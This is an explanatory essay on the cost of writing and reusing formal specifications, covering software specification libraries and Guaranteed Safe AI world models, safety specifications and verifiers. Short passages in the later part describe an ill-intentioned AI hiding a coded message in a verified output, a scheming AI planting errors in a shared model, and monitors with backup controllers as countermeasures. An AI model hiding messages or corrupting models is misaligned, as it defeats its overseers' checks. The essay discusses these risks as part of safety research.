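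Signal's protocol is an unusually favourable case for expert review because several major apps use it and can all benefit from one set of specifications. The project covered only parts of the protocol. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before the approach reaches all software.

In the work by Yang and colleagues, experts needed several person-weeks to write and cross-review 164 specifications for small functions. If "several" means three to six, each specification took about 45 to 90 minutes. With AI drafting and a few well-chosen questions, ten minutes seems possible for a function of that size, though this is a guess.

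The pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied included 22,556 bug fixes and new features. Specifying and reviewing them would take between 17,000 and 34,000 hours at 45 to 90 minutes each. At ten minutes each, it would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. AI would have removed most of the human effort, but the remaining work would still grow with every new fix or feature.

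Many of those changes would need more than ten minutes, because reading is only part of the work. Dodds's clients were slow to answer his questions because they had never considered the situations he described. An AI system can raise such questions earlier and explain what follows from each answer, but the client still has to decide. For a request that leaves the client nothing to decide, such as an exact translation of an old program, the time needed could fall almost to zero.

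None of these figures measures how long a person takes to review a specification. TiCoder's study comes closest, but the results Lahiri reports cover accuracy and mental effort, not time. A proper measurement would time people as they reviewed AI-drafted specifications, some containing known errors, and count the errors they missed. The error count is needed because people can approve a bad specification very quickly, and even expert reviewers had labelled the faulty common-elements specification strong.

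## Reusing libraries of specifications

An artifact usually shares some of its requirements with many others. Two programs that exchange signed messages, for instance, must agree on the message format and the signature scheme. If people specify and check these shared requirements once and keep them in a library, later specifications can refer to them, and some of s and v moves into the shared cost F.

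The best candidates for reuse are specifications of things that separately written programs must agree on, such as processors' instruction sets, network protocols, file formats, and the calls that an operating system offers to applications. Common data structures, such as maps and sorted lists, are also worth defining once. RISC-V, an open instruction set, has an official formal model, written in a language called Sail, that several companies and projects use as the reference for their own proofs. *Machine readable specifications at scale* observes, however, that most real-world systems have no well-tested, up-to-date specification that a machine can read.

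### Assembling a specification from parts

Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, assembled a specification for a program that checks signatures on COSE messages. COSE is an internet standard for signed and encrypted data. Its messages use a binary encoding called CBOR, and a schema in a language called CDDL sets out which fields each message may contain. The checker takes a public key and a message, and returns the message's payload if the signature is valid. Any payload it returns must satisfy five clauses:

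| Clause | Where the definition comes from |
|---|---|
| The message decodes as a signed COSE message | The shared CBOR and CDDL specifications, plus the COSE schema |
| Its payload field holds the returned payload | New |
| Its signature is 64 bytes long | New |
| The signed bytes combine the header and the payload as COSE requires | The COSE standard |
| The Ed25519 signature check accepts the key, those bytes and the signature | A shared cryptography specification |

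Ramananandro and colleagues wrote specifications of CBOR and CDDL that run to about 6,000 lines each, plus some 49,000 lines of implementation and proof. With these shared parts in place, the schema for one type of COSE key is a single line, which a tool turns into a verified parser. The team used the same tool for a secure-boot protocol, and dozens of other standards have CDDL schemas.

The team still had to check the COSE schema. It differed in two places from the standard's prose, which is the binding version. For example, the prose forbids two particular header fields from appearing together, but the schema allowed them to.

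The assembled specification also has a gap that no library definition could close. It restricts only the payloads that the checker returns, so a checker that rejected every message would satisfy it.

### Eight to ten big specifications

In *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece published in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2025, Broy, Ruess and Shankar propose building a library like this for the software that everything else depends on. They want 8 to 10 "big" specifications that engineers can combine, covering areas such as instruction sets, real-time operating systems, cryptographic libraries, databases and compilation. Work on some of the pieces is under way, including RISC-V, seL4 and WebAssembly (a portable code format that browsers run). But they say there are still too few specifications that fit together to build real applications.

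Broy and colleagues estimate that the library would take a coordinated effort of 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 for each specification. They base this on their experience of large verification projects and give no breakdown. The estimate for each specification is 30 to 45 times the effort the seL4 team spent writing its abstract specification. Much of the difference may be the effort needed to reach agreement, since Broy and colleagues describe the work as largely a social process among people with different interests.

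At 1,700 working hours a year, 110 person-years is 187,000 hours. That is 187 hours per artifact across 1,000 artifacts, far more than the 15 hours of specification (s + v) in the earlier worked example, but only 11 minutes per artifact across a million.

The library's own cost is only part of the sum, because it won't cover everything an artifact needs. If it covers a share r of the 15 hours, and finding, adapting and connecting the parts takes c hours, then

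specification hours per artifact = 187,000/N + 15(1 − r) + c

Suppose r is 60%, which leaves 6 hours, and c is 2 hours. Both figures are invented.

| Artifacts (N) | Share of the library | Still to specify | Finding and connecting | Total hours per artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 187 | 6 | 2 | 195 |
| 10,000 | 18.7 | 6 | 2 | 26.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 6 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 8.2 |

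On these figures, the library saves more time than it took to build after about 27,000 artifacts. At a million, it cuts the total from 15 million hours to 8.2 million, and nearly all of the remaining hours still grow with the number of artifacts. The result is much more sensitive to r and c than to the 110 person-years. If connecting the parts took 9 hours, the library would not make up the time spent building it, however many artifacts used it.

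Nobody seems to have measured r. The COSE project comes closest, with 12,000 lines of shared specification and very short schemas for each new format, but line counts are a poor guide to the hours spent writing a specification. A given format uses only some of the shared lines, and the few new lines may contain all the decisions.

People can also reuse experience of writing specifications. *KBSpec* (Wang and Sun, 2026) gave a language model a store of 83 tutorials, examples and repair tips for JML, a specification language for Java, and added to it whenever an attempt passed the verifier. This raised pass rates by 14 to 32% over earlier methods. Such a store should speed up the remaining drafting, but it helps less with v.

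### Parsers for 20 network formats

Most network standards describe their formats in prose and diagrams. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, generates verified parsers for many of these formats from descriptions in a small language called 3D. The programmer lists the fields in order, with their sizes and any constraints. A format with two four-byte numbers, where the second must be at least as large as the first, needs two lines for its fields. EverParse then builds the parser from components its developers have already proved correct. Every parser therefore comes with a proof that it is memory safe, that its arithmetic never overflows, and that it accepts exactly the inputs the description allows.

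*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro et al., 2022) reports on EverParse's use in Windows. The team described nearly 100 kinds of message that pass between virtual machines and the Windows kernel. They wrote 5,026 lines of specification, or about 50 per message, which EverParse turned into some 22,000 lines of C. Even with the language, components and proofs all in F\*, each message needed about a page of specification. Some formats were proprietary and had changed over many years, so the team had to work out what they were.

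It would be useful to know how many hours each page took. A later paper from the same group gives 18 months for the whole job, but Swamy and colleagues give 18 months as the time they had maintained the code in Windows, and they don't say how long the descriptions took to write.

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Lahiri credits with 20 verified parsers. The system uses three AI agents running on GPT-4. One explains the standard, another writes the 3D description, and a third runs the compiler and tests and reports any errors. The descriptions average 26 lines.

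The tests needed a way to determine which packets were valid. The team used Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, and with its results the agents produced a passing description for 9 of the 20 formats. Most of the others failed because Wireshark accepts packets that the standard forbids. Two team members checked the results against the standards and corrected them by hand, after which the system had at least one passing description for every format.

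Some of those corrections were judgement calls. The standard for RTP, a protocol for sending audio and video, says that it defines version 2 but doesn't clearly say that a parser must reject other version numbers. Wireshark accepts them, the agents' descriptions consistently rejected them, and the authors sided with the agents. Newer models would make far fewer of the syntax errors that slowed GPT-4 down, but someone would still need to settle questions like this.

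Passing the tests also doesn't make a description complete. The agents' description of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, had 3 constraints, while an expert's had 17. But the experts made mistakes too. Three of the seven descriptions that EverParse's developers had written for these formats were wrong. Two had a field that was too short, and the third lacked a constraint on the length. Fakhoury and colleagues found these errors with a tool that compares two descriptions and produces a packet that one accepts and the other rejects. This is possible because 3D is so small, and it would rarely be practical for programs in a general-purpose language.

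EverParse would have turned each faulty description into a verified parser, and every program that used the parser would have contained the same mistake. But one correction fixes the mistake in all of them, as with the overflow in the Lean runtime.

### One machine model for many Ethereum programs

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs, called contracts, on a virtual machine. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes a project in which AI agents implement that machine's instructions in RISC-V assembly and prove them correct in Lean. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes 30 RISC-V instructions, because each register holds only 64 bits. The core of the specification is short. It requires the code to replace the top two stack entries, a and b, with a + b.

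The specification for a bitwise AND has the same form, with a different result. Both specifications rely on the project's model of RISC-V and its definition of how a 256-bit number is stored in memory as four pieces. According to the *evm.asm* project page, proofs link its RISC-V model to one fixed release of the official Sail model. For each new instruction, the agents mainly have to write the expression for the result and list the registers that the code overwrites.

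Someone still has to compare that expression with Ethereum's own definition. This is easy for addition, where the expression is a + b, but for division the reader has to know that Ethereum defines x / 0 as 0. The project's page warns that AI wrote these specifications and that nobody has validated them against Ethereum's. It also describes the project as an experiment whose direction is under review.

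The instructions then have to work together. The project's interpreter runs 91 instructions, but only 13 have a specification for the code that handles them inside the interpreter. The program that validates a whole block of transactions has no independent specification. The developers wrote their own and admit that relying on it is circular, because a proof that cites it would not reveal a mistake in it. They are asking for a specification from outside the project. That specification would have to allow several outputs for some malformed inputs, because existing validators disagree about them, as PDF readers do about faulty files.

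In *EVM-Smith*, AI systems write contracts that run on the Ethereum virtual machine and prove them safe. It reuses a Lean model of the machine by Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, along with a library of proofs about what can happen to a contract between transactions. One of its examples is WETH, a contract that holds users' ether (Ethereum's currency) and records how much each user owns. The main theorem is that the recorded balances never add up to more than the ether the contract holds.

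The machine model doesn't include that theorem. Someone had to choose solvency as the property to prove, and the proof depends on five assumptions specific to this contract. Users also want more than solvency, because a contract that never let anyone withdraw would still be solvent.

### Logic that no library contains

The WETH example shows the main limit on r. A library can define how a machine, a format or a protocol works, but each application usually has its own purpose. In his article for Galois, Dodds suggests that the real top-level specification of a web browser may be its user stories, short accounts of what people want to do with it. These are very hard to express formally, and a shared specification of the processor or the operating system does little to define them.

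Domain-specific languages like 3D partly solve this problem. Lahiri puts them at the far end of a range that begins with simple tests, because a description in such a language is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. Nobody has to write the program and the specification separately. This works when many artifacts follow the same pattern and vary only within it, as network formats do.

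The pattern has to be narrow, so it excludes some formats. The version of 3D used in Windows had no recursion, so it could not describe documents with parts nested to any depth. For one Windows message, Swamy and colleagues could check the layout only by adding small pieces of ordinary code to the description, which made it harder to tell whether the description was right.

Each language also has its own N. A company that builds payroll systems for hundreds of employers might recover the cost of designing a language for pay rules. Designing a language for a feature that one team wants once would take far longer than writing the specification.

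### Correct parts, wrong connections

A specification can also be wrong where it refers to the library. The clearest evidence comes from an audit of SP1 Hypercube, which produces short cryptographic proofs that a RISC-V program ran correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct, announced that it and Nethermind had verified all 62 of the system's core instructions against the official RISC-V model. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The table covers the other 11.

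| Instructions | Number | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Loading 2 or 4 bytes from memory | 4 | The theorem asks the official model about a 1-byte load, and the proof is unfinished |
| Loading 1 byte | 2 | The proof is unfinished |
| Loading 8 bytes, and two instructions that build large constants | 3 | There is no theorem |
| Comparing a register with a constant | 1 | Two assumptions contradict each other |
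| Jumping to an address computed from a register | 1 | An assumption excludes some valid jumps |

In the first row, the official model was right, but the theorem passed it the number 1 where it needed 2 or 4. A finished proof would have shown that the system loads the wrong amount of data. A copy-and-paste mistake introduced the contradictory assumptions, which made that proof trivial, though the instruction itself turned out to be fine.

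The jump instruction had a bug. RISC-V adds a constant to the register and then sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero, but SP1 left out the second step. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover the cases where that step matters. In those cases SP1 crashed instead of producing a proof, and Succinct fixed this in its next release. Gunton found the bug with the official RISC-V test suite, another shared artifact that nobody had to write for SP1.

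The per-instruction theorems also leave a larger gap, because each covers a single step. Showing that a whole program ran correctly also requires proof that the steps connect properly and that memory stays consistent between them, and the announcement had listed both as assumptions. Gunton recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system. That would help with this kind of error, because a part that doesn't fit would block the larger proof.

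Axiom, a company with a similar system called OpenVM, has since proved that all 45 of its instructions match the same official model and that memory stays consistent. Connecting the parts is therefore feasible, though Axiom had to do that work for its own system. AI can do some of the checking. An AI agent found the wrong load sizes and the contradictory assumptions by listing every theorem with its assumptions and judging whether each was reasonable under the RISC-V specification. This work belongs in c in the formula, and SP1 suggests that c is easy to underestimate.

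### When a standard changes

A library also has to be updated when the system it describes changes. The Lean model behind *EVM-Smith* still uses the contract-deletion rules from before Ethereum's Cancun upgrade. A proof that uses the model remains valid, but it applies to a machine with the old rules.

The usual answer is to give every specification a version number and record which version each proof uses. The *evm.asm* project does this for the official RISC-V model. The published SP1 proofs don't include the version of SP1 they cover, and Gunton recommends recording both that version and the exact version of the official model. With version numbers, people can see which proofs are out of date, but someone still has to update those proofs.

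Maintaining the library would take little work. If upkeep took a tenth of the original effort every year, that would be 11 person-years annually, or about a minute for each of a million new artifacts. Updating the artifacts already in use would take more work. AI could redo their proofs, but wherever the standard now requires different behaviour, someone might have to decide whether the artifact should follow.

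Tools can reduce the number of artifacts that need such a decision. Broy and colleagues describe a browser for standards documents from the research institute SRI that traces the effect of a proposed change down to the implementation and can confirm that a particular implementation stays correct. When Swamy and colleagues reorganised their Windows descriptions, they proved that the new ones had the same meaning as the old, so nobody had to review the parsers again.

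### Steering AI towards specified components

An AI system can usually meet a request in several ways, so its developers could steer it towards components that already have specifications. 3DGen does this for parsers by having the agents write 3D instead of C. Steering raises r in the formula. If coverage rose from 60% to 80%, the time left per artifact would fall from 6 hours to 3, not counting the time needed to connect the parts.

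Reusing specifications narrows the range of possible outputs, and how much that matters depends on what is excluded. Sometimes faster code is excluded. The developer in zkSecurity's account considered CompCert, a verified C compiler, but the code it produces runs 10 to 20% slower than optimised code from the standard compiler, GCC. That was too slow for a system meant to prove a whole Ethereum block in seconds. Reuse doesn't always sacrifice speed, since EverParse's parsers met Microsoft's requirement of no more than 2% processing overhead.

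In other cases the artifact handles fewer inputs. CBOR allows more than one encoding of the same data, but the parser by Ramananandro and colleagues accepts only the standard "deterministic" one, so it rejects some valid COSE messages from other programs.

Users would not care about many of the choices that steering changes. Few people mind which file format an application uses internally, so an AI system can save work by picking a well-specified one instead of inventing its own. But new features made up 36 to 43% of agents' changes in the two samples described earlier. A steered system could build a feature's storage and networking from library parts, but the rules of the feature itself would still need a specification. If the system changed the feature to fit the library, s would fall only because the user got something other than what they asked for, which widens the intent gap. Nobody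 appears to have measured how often this would happen.

Steering also reduces variety in a way users don't see. When many teams write their own parsers, the parsers handle some inputs differently, and the differences expose mistakes. The faulty EverParse descriptions were discovered because an AI system had written a second set without seeing the first. If every artifact relied on one description, nobody could make that comparison. The library's maintainers could preserve it by having two groups specify each component independently. Even if that doubled the work on the whole library, it would add only another 11 minutes per artifact over a million artifacts.

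## Reusing a world model and a safety specification

Libraries of specifications mostly describe software and the machines that run it. An AI system that manages a power grid or drives a car also affects things outside the computer, and a specification of only its inputs and outputs doesn't cover those effects. Guaranteed safe AI adds a world model to describe them. People would write the world model and a safety specification once, then check a long series of outputs against both.

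### The design and its levels

In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, the world model predicts what an output would do, and the safety specification defines which results are acceptable. A third component, the verifier, produces a proof that the output meets the specification, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system proposes an output, such as a schedule for a power station, and the output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The verifier can also approve a whole controller before anyone switches it on, in which case one proof covers everything the controller later does.

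A safety specification can be very short. Dalrymple gave an example in the original plan for ARIA's research programme, which he directed before Ammann took over:

P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 0.0001

Nothing in this line is specific to grids or cars. The hard work is defining "harm" and building a world model that can predict what happens with and without the AI system.

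Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and safety specifications by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. The last column in each table gives a judgement, not taken from their paper, of how widely people could reuse each type.

| Level | World model | Could it serve many outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | No |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Yes, but nobody can audit it |
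| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Yes, in domains where it passes the tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Yes, within the audited domain |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Yes, and some parts could serve several domains |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Yes, in any domain, but few safety requirements are this general |

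| Level | Safety specification | Could it serve many outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No |
| 1 | The verdict of a pool of human judges | No, because the judges must assess each new system |
| 2 | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI system interprets | Yes, but without a proof |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Yes, within a domain |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Yes, and a learned concept could serve several domains |
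| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Yes, and some parts could serve several domains |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Yes, after a large initial effort |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want in any context | Yes, for every output in every domain |

Most levels allow some reuse, but only a level 7 specification would let people stop writing specifications altogether, and nobody is close to having one. Level 3 specifications are much more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers who design automatic controllers already routinely write safety specifications, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region.

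### What people would reuse

The claim that costs amortize began as a comparison with thorough safety testing, which is expensive and which a developer has to pay for again with each new AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that checking the next AI system would cost much less once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann also describes reuse from one AI model to the next. Both sources say only that reuse may lower the cost.

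Within one domain, a world model and a safety specification can plausibly be reused across AI models. If a grid operator replaces its AI system with a newer one, the cables and their safety limits stay the same. But this saves work only when the operator changes systems, which might be once a year.

The cost per artifact depends more on whether one world model can serve all the outputs in its domain, because a single AI system may produce thousands of plans. Reuse across domains would mean that work on the power grid also reduces the work needed for, say, hospital logistics. The amortization claim doesn't clearly distinguish these cases, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

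### Charging cars on one transformer

Suppose 100 homes share a transformer with a limit of 200 kilowatts (kW). Every day an AI system plans which electric cars will charge in each half-hour of the next day, at 7 kW per car. The world model adds the power used for charging to the power the homes use for everything else. Nobody knows that other use in advance, so the model gives only a range for it, from 0.3 to 1.2 kW per home. The safety specification is that the total never exceeds 200 kW.

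In the worst case the homes use 120 kW, which leaves 80 kW for cars. Charging 11 cars at once takes 77 kW and charging 12 takes 84 kW, so the verifier only has to check that a plan never charges more than 11 cars in any half-hour. Nobody has to write anything new for the next day's plan.

With 1,000 neighbourhoods, the system would produce 365,000 daily plans a year under the same rule. Each neighbourhood has its own transformer and number of homes, so someone has to supply and check those details, but only once per neighbourhood unless they change.

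A plan that never charges any cars also passes the rule, which is the same weakness many of the faulty specifications described earlier have. Ammann would add a separate requirement for the task, so the system must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Here the goal might be that every car is ready when its owner needs it. That requirement is also reusable, since each owner only has to enter a departure time.

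Real grids need a more complicated model, but controllers can share it in the same way. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trained a separate neural network for each device on a local grid, using one model of how alternating current flows through the grid. Each device makes its own decisions from local readings, without communicating with the others. This training doesn't prove that the controllers will stay within the model's limits, but it shows that one physical model can serve many controllers.

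### What a new domain costs

If building and checking a domain's world model and safety specification takes K hours, and the domain has n outputs, each output's share is K/n hours. The table uses an invented value of 3,000 hours for K.

| Outputs in the domain (n) | Share of the domain's cost per output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 300 hours |
| 200 | 15 hours |
| 10,000 | 18 minutes |
| 365,000 | 30 seconds |

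Specifying and checking each artifact separately took 15 hours in the earlier worked example. On these figures, a shared model saves time only if the domain has more than 200 outputs, and the car-charging example exceeds 200 plans on the first day.

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of K, but two projects give a rough idea. GradMAP came out of SAGEflex, one of nine teams that ARIA funded to prepare applications of its approach. According to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the team set out to develop rigorous safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for devices such as car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* gives the project's dates as February 2025 to May 2026. Even one person working full-time for those 15 months would work about 2,100 hours.

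PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists as its key outputs GradMAP and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency. Both are control methods, not safety specifications. The project also involved new research and building a platform, so its duration is only loosely related to the cost of a model and specification. Another team working on a grid could presumably start from some of the same equations.

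A team in a different industry could reuse much less. Ammann's programme also funded a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of its processes. They would still have needed to do all of those interviews if they had started with a finished model of the power grid.

### Advice and other open-ended outputs

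A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify than a charging plan. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to cover much of ordinary life. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to determine what a black-box system believes, which is also difficult.

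People also disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a measure that tracks harm well under normal conditions may stop tracking it once an AI system optimises for that measure. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

Ammann accepts this limit. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she writes that the approach isn't promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She also considers it less suitable for chaotic systems and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Car charging avoids the problem of individual behavior because the total demand of 100 homes is much easier to predict than the demand of one.

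Engineers can sometimes specify a whole system even when they can't fully specify one of its components. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians has no complete specification. Engineers can still specify that the car must not hit anyone. A chatbot has no larger system around it to specify, because its text goes straight to a person.

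Even in a suitable domain, an AI system with bad intentions could hide something in an output that meets the specification, such as a coded message in the order that cars charge. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that only one output meets the specification. The AI system could then only give that output or decline to answer. This takes more specification work, because thousands of charging plans might be safe and someone would have to add rules until only one remained. She also suggests a looser version that limits how much information the choice of output could carry.

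A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit within such restrictions. The answer would also indicate how many AI outputs could share a world model, but nobody seems to have a good estimate.

### Many narrow applications

Ammann responds to the criticism that this approach is narrow by arguing that the workflow can be general even if each application is not. People would use the same tools and procedure to build separate applications for electricity grids, supply chains and screening DNA orders. Together, these applications could cover a wide range of uses.

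This does bring back a cost per domain. If e is the small cost that remains for each output, the total becomes

C = F + Σ K + N × e

where the sum runs over the domains. The common tools belong in F, but K recurs whenever someone applies the workflow to a new domain. This is still a big improvement when each domain has many outputs. For a software feature that one team wants once, the "domain" has a single output, so K is just s + v under another name.

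The total could still fall if K shrinks from one domain to the next. Ammann expects AI to speed up the modelling, but she wants human experts to be able to audit every model, because a mistaken or scheming AI system could otherwise put errors into a model that everything else relies on.

A common modelling language could help too. Ammann's programme funded 22 teams of theorists to work on languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The intended result is a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Dalrymple's original plan gives an example of why models from different domains should fit together: an epidemic lockdown changes the demand for electricity. With a common language, the grid's operators could connect their model to somebody else's epidemic model.

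In the programme's current plan, Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this language with the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which led to the database language SQL. With SQL, people don't have to invent a new way to query every database, but each organisation still has to decide what goes in its own tables. Dalrymple's plan likewise avoids a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist, because the world is too complicated for one, so experts in each domain have to supply that content.

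### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who developed the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't remove the hard part of making AI safe. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. A proof relative to a world model is useful only if the model matches reality closely enough, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and working out whether each one is a real problem.

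Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann answers, makes a similar point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems will only ever apply to simplified and uncertain descriptions of them.

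Ammann agrees that every model is a simplification, but she replies that a model can be true without being exact. The charging model's claim that a home will use at most 1.2 kW at 6 p.m. may be correct even though the model doesn't predict the actual figure. If every claim of this kind is correct, any plan that passes is safe. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't.

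Because of this caution, the verifier rejects some safe plans. On an evening when homes use 0.8 kW on average, up to 17 cars could charge without overloading the transformer, but the verifier would allow only 11. If the modellers were less sure and raised the upper limit to 2 kW per home, the verifier would have to assume that the homes alone could use all 200 kW. The guarantee would still be true but useless, because no car could ever charge.

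In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds denies that people can build over-approximations that are both sound and useful for the systems under discussion. Dalrymple and colleagues counter this kind of pessimism in general terms, arguing that an AI system that can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world quite well, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But a prediction inside a neural network isn't a model that people can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that models of human behaviour may have to trade readability for accuracy. They suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours, which makes the model more cautious again.

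#### The DNA-synthesis dispute

The argument was most specific about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed that these machines should come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each piece of DNA is safe for humans, which he said would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he thinks the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Dickson thought predicting whether a virus is harmful would require a molecular simulation of a whole human body.

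Ammann argues that a much smaller model would be enough to show that a virus can't infect anyone. To infect a person, a virus has to get into a cell. The model could pair each protein the virus's genes code for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and calculate whether the two could interact in a way that lets the virus in. If no pair could, the virus can't infect anyone. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres.

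This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because they too need to enter cells. In the longer term, Ammann proposes developing antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein and refusing to make DNA only when no antibody is possible. She says this is beyond current capabilities. Her test covers only viruses entering cells, while the specification by Dalrymple and colleagues also covers toxic chemicals.

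Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed working out automatically which DNA is safe. They assumed that a body such as a biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and that the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, also mentions machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that requires a list of forbidden sequences instead.

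These proposals divide the work between shared cost and per-artifact cost in very different ways:

| What the machine checks | Work to do once | Work that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is not on a list of known pathogens | Compile the list | Add each newly discovered pathogen |
| The sequence is on an approved list | Set up the board and its rules | Have the board judge every new sequence that someone wants |
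| No protein from the sequence could help a virus enter a human cell | Build a model that doesn't yet exist | Decide on exceptions for useful sequences that fail |

The approved list makes the proof easy because the biology is assessed outside the proof, but people must again decide on each new sequence. A computer could use the cell-entry model to assess any number of new sequences, but the model requires a scientific advance that may be a long way off. A list of known pathogens is the most practical of these options, but it doesn't protect against new pathogens.

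Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves into the shared model, but this can reduce the work per artifact, because a hard problem there needs solving only once. The objection is much stronger when nobody can build the model, or when the model is so conservative that it rules out most of what people want.

### How accurate a shared model must be

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

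(1 − ε)^n

An error rate of one in a thousand sounds low, but over 1,000 steps the guarantee is only 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

| Steps (n) | Guarantee if ε = 0.001 | Guarantee if ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90.5% |

With half-hour steps, 1,000 steps cover about three weeks of car charging. A 99% guarantee for a year would need an error rate of about one in 1.7 million per step.

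These figures are lower limits, not forecasts, because the model can be wrong without causing an accident, for instance when homes use more power than it allows for on a night when few cars are charging. But the formula holds only if the chance of an error at each step stays at or below ε whatever happened in earlier steps. Without that condition, a 0.1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps could mean exactly one error in every run, so the guarantee falls to zero.

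The same arithmetic applies if n counts outputs instead of steps. Each output that relies on a shared model is another chance for the model to be wrong, so a 99% guarantee that all n outputs are safe requires an error rate of roughly 0.01/n. Ten times as many outputs require a tenth of the error rate. K is therefore not entirely fixed and can grow with the number of outputs, though nobody knows by how much.

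Like a mistake in a shared library, an error in a shared model can affect many outputs at once. If most homes switched to electric heating and nobody updated the 1.2 kW limit, transformers in all 1,000 neighbourhoods could overload on the same cold evening.

Checking shorter plans strengthens the guarantee for each plan but does not, by itself, strengthen it for the whole period. If ε is 0.001, one day of charging, which is 48 steps, has a guarantee of about 95%. Over 21 days, the guarantee falls back to about 36%, unless someone uses each day's measurements to check the model as well as the plan.

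The proposals therefore include a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup controller if they don't match. In the charging example, the backup could stop all cars from charging as soon as the homes' demand went above 120 kW, leaving the transformer 80 kW to spare. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still make the system safe after the next couple of steps, so no proof about the distant future is needed.

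Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The formula suggests that both are useful, because the proof covers mistakes in the plan and the monitor can catch mistakes in the model. Someone still has to design a backup for each domain, and some domains don't have an easy one, such as self-driving, where a car can't just switch off its controller on a motorway.

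### ARIA's change of direction

Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposals "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project. ARIA set out to provide one through its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. In his original plan, first published in February 2024, Dalrymple promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or running clinical trials. Success in one domain would have been good evidence that many outputs can share a world model, and success in a second could have shown how much of the first model can be reused.

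The plan changed before that happened. Dalrymple stopped a funding call for machine-learning research, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway. The £18 million for that research went towards the common tools instead. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet, including those that power grids and water systems use.

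ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications but let the existing projects finish. Ammann's programme page again gives the rapid progress of AI as the reason. The original strategy had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI models openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

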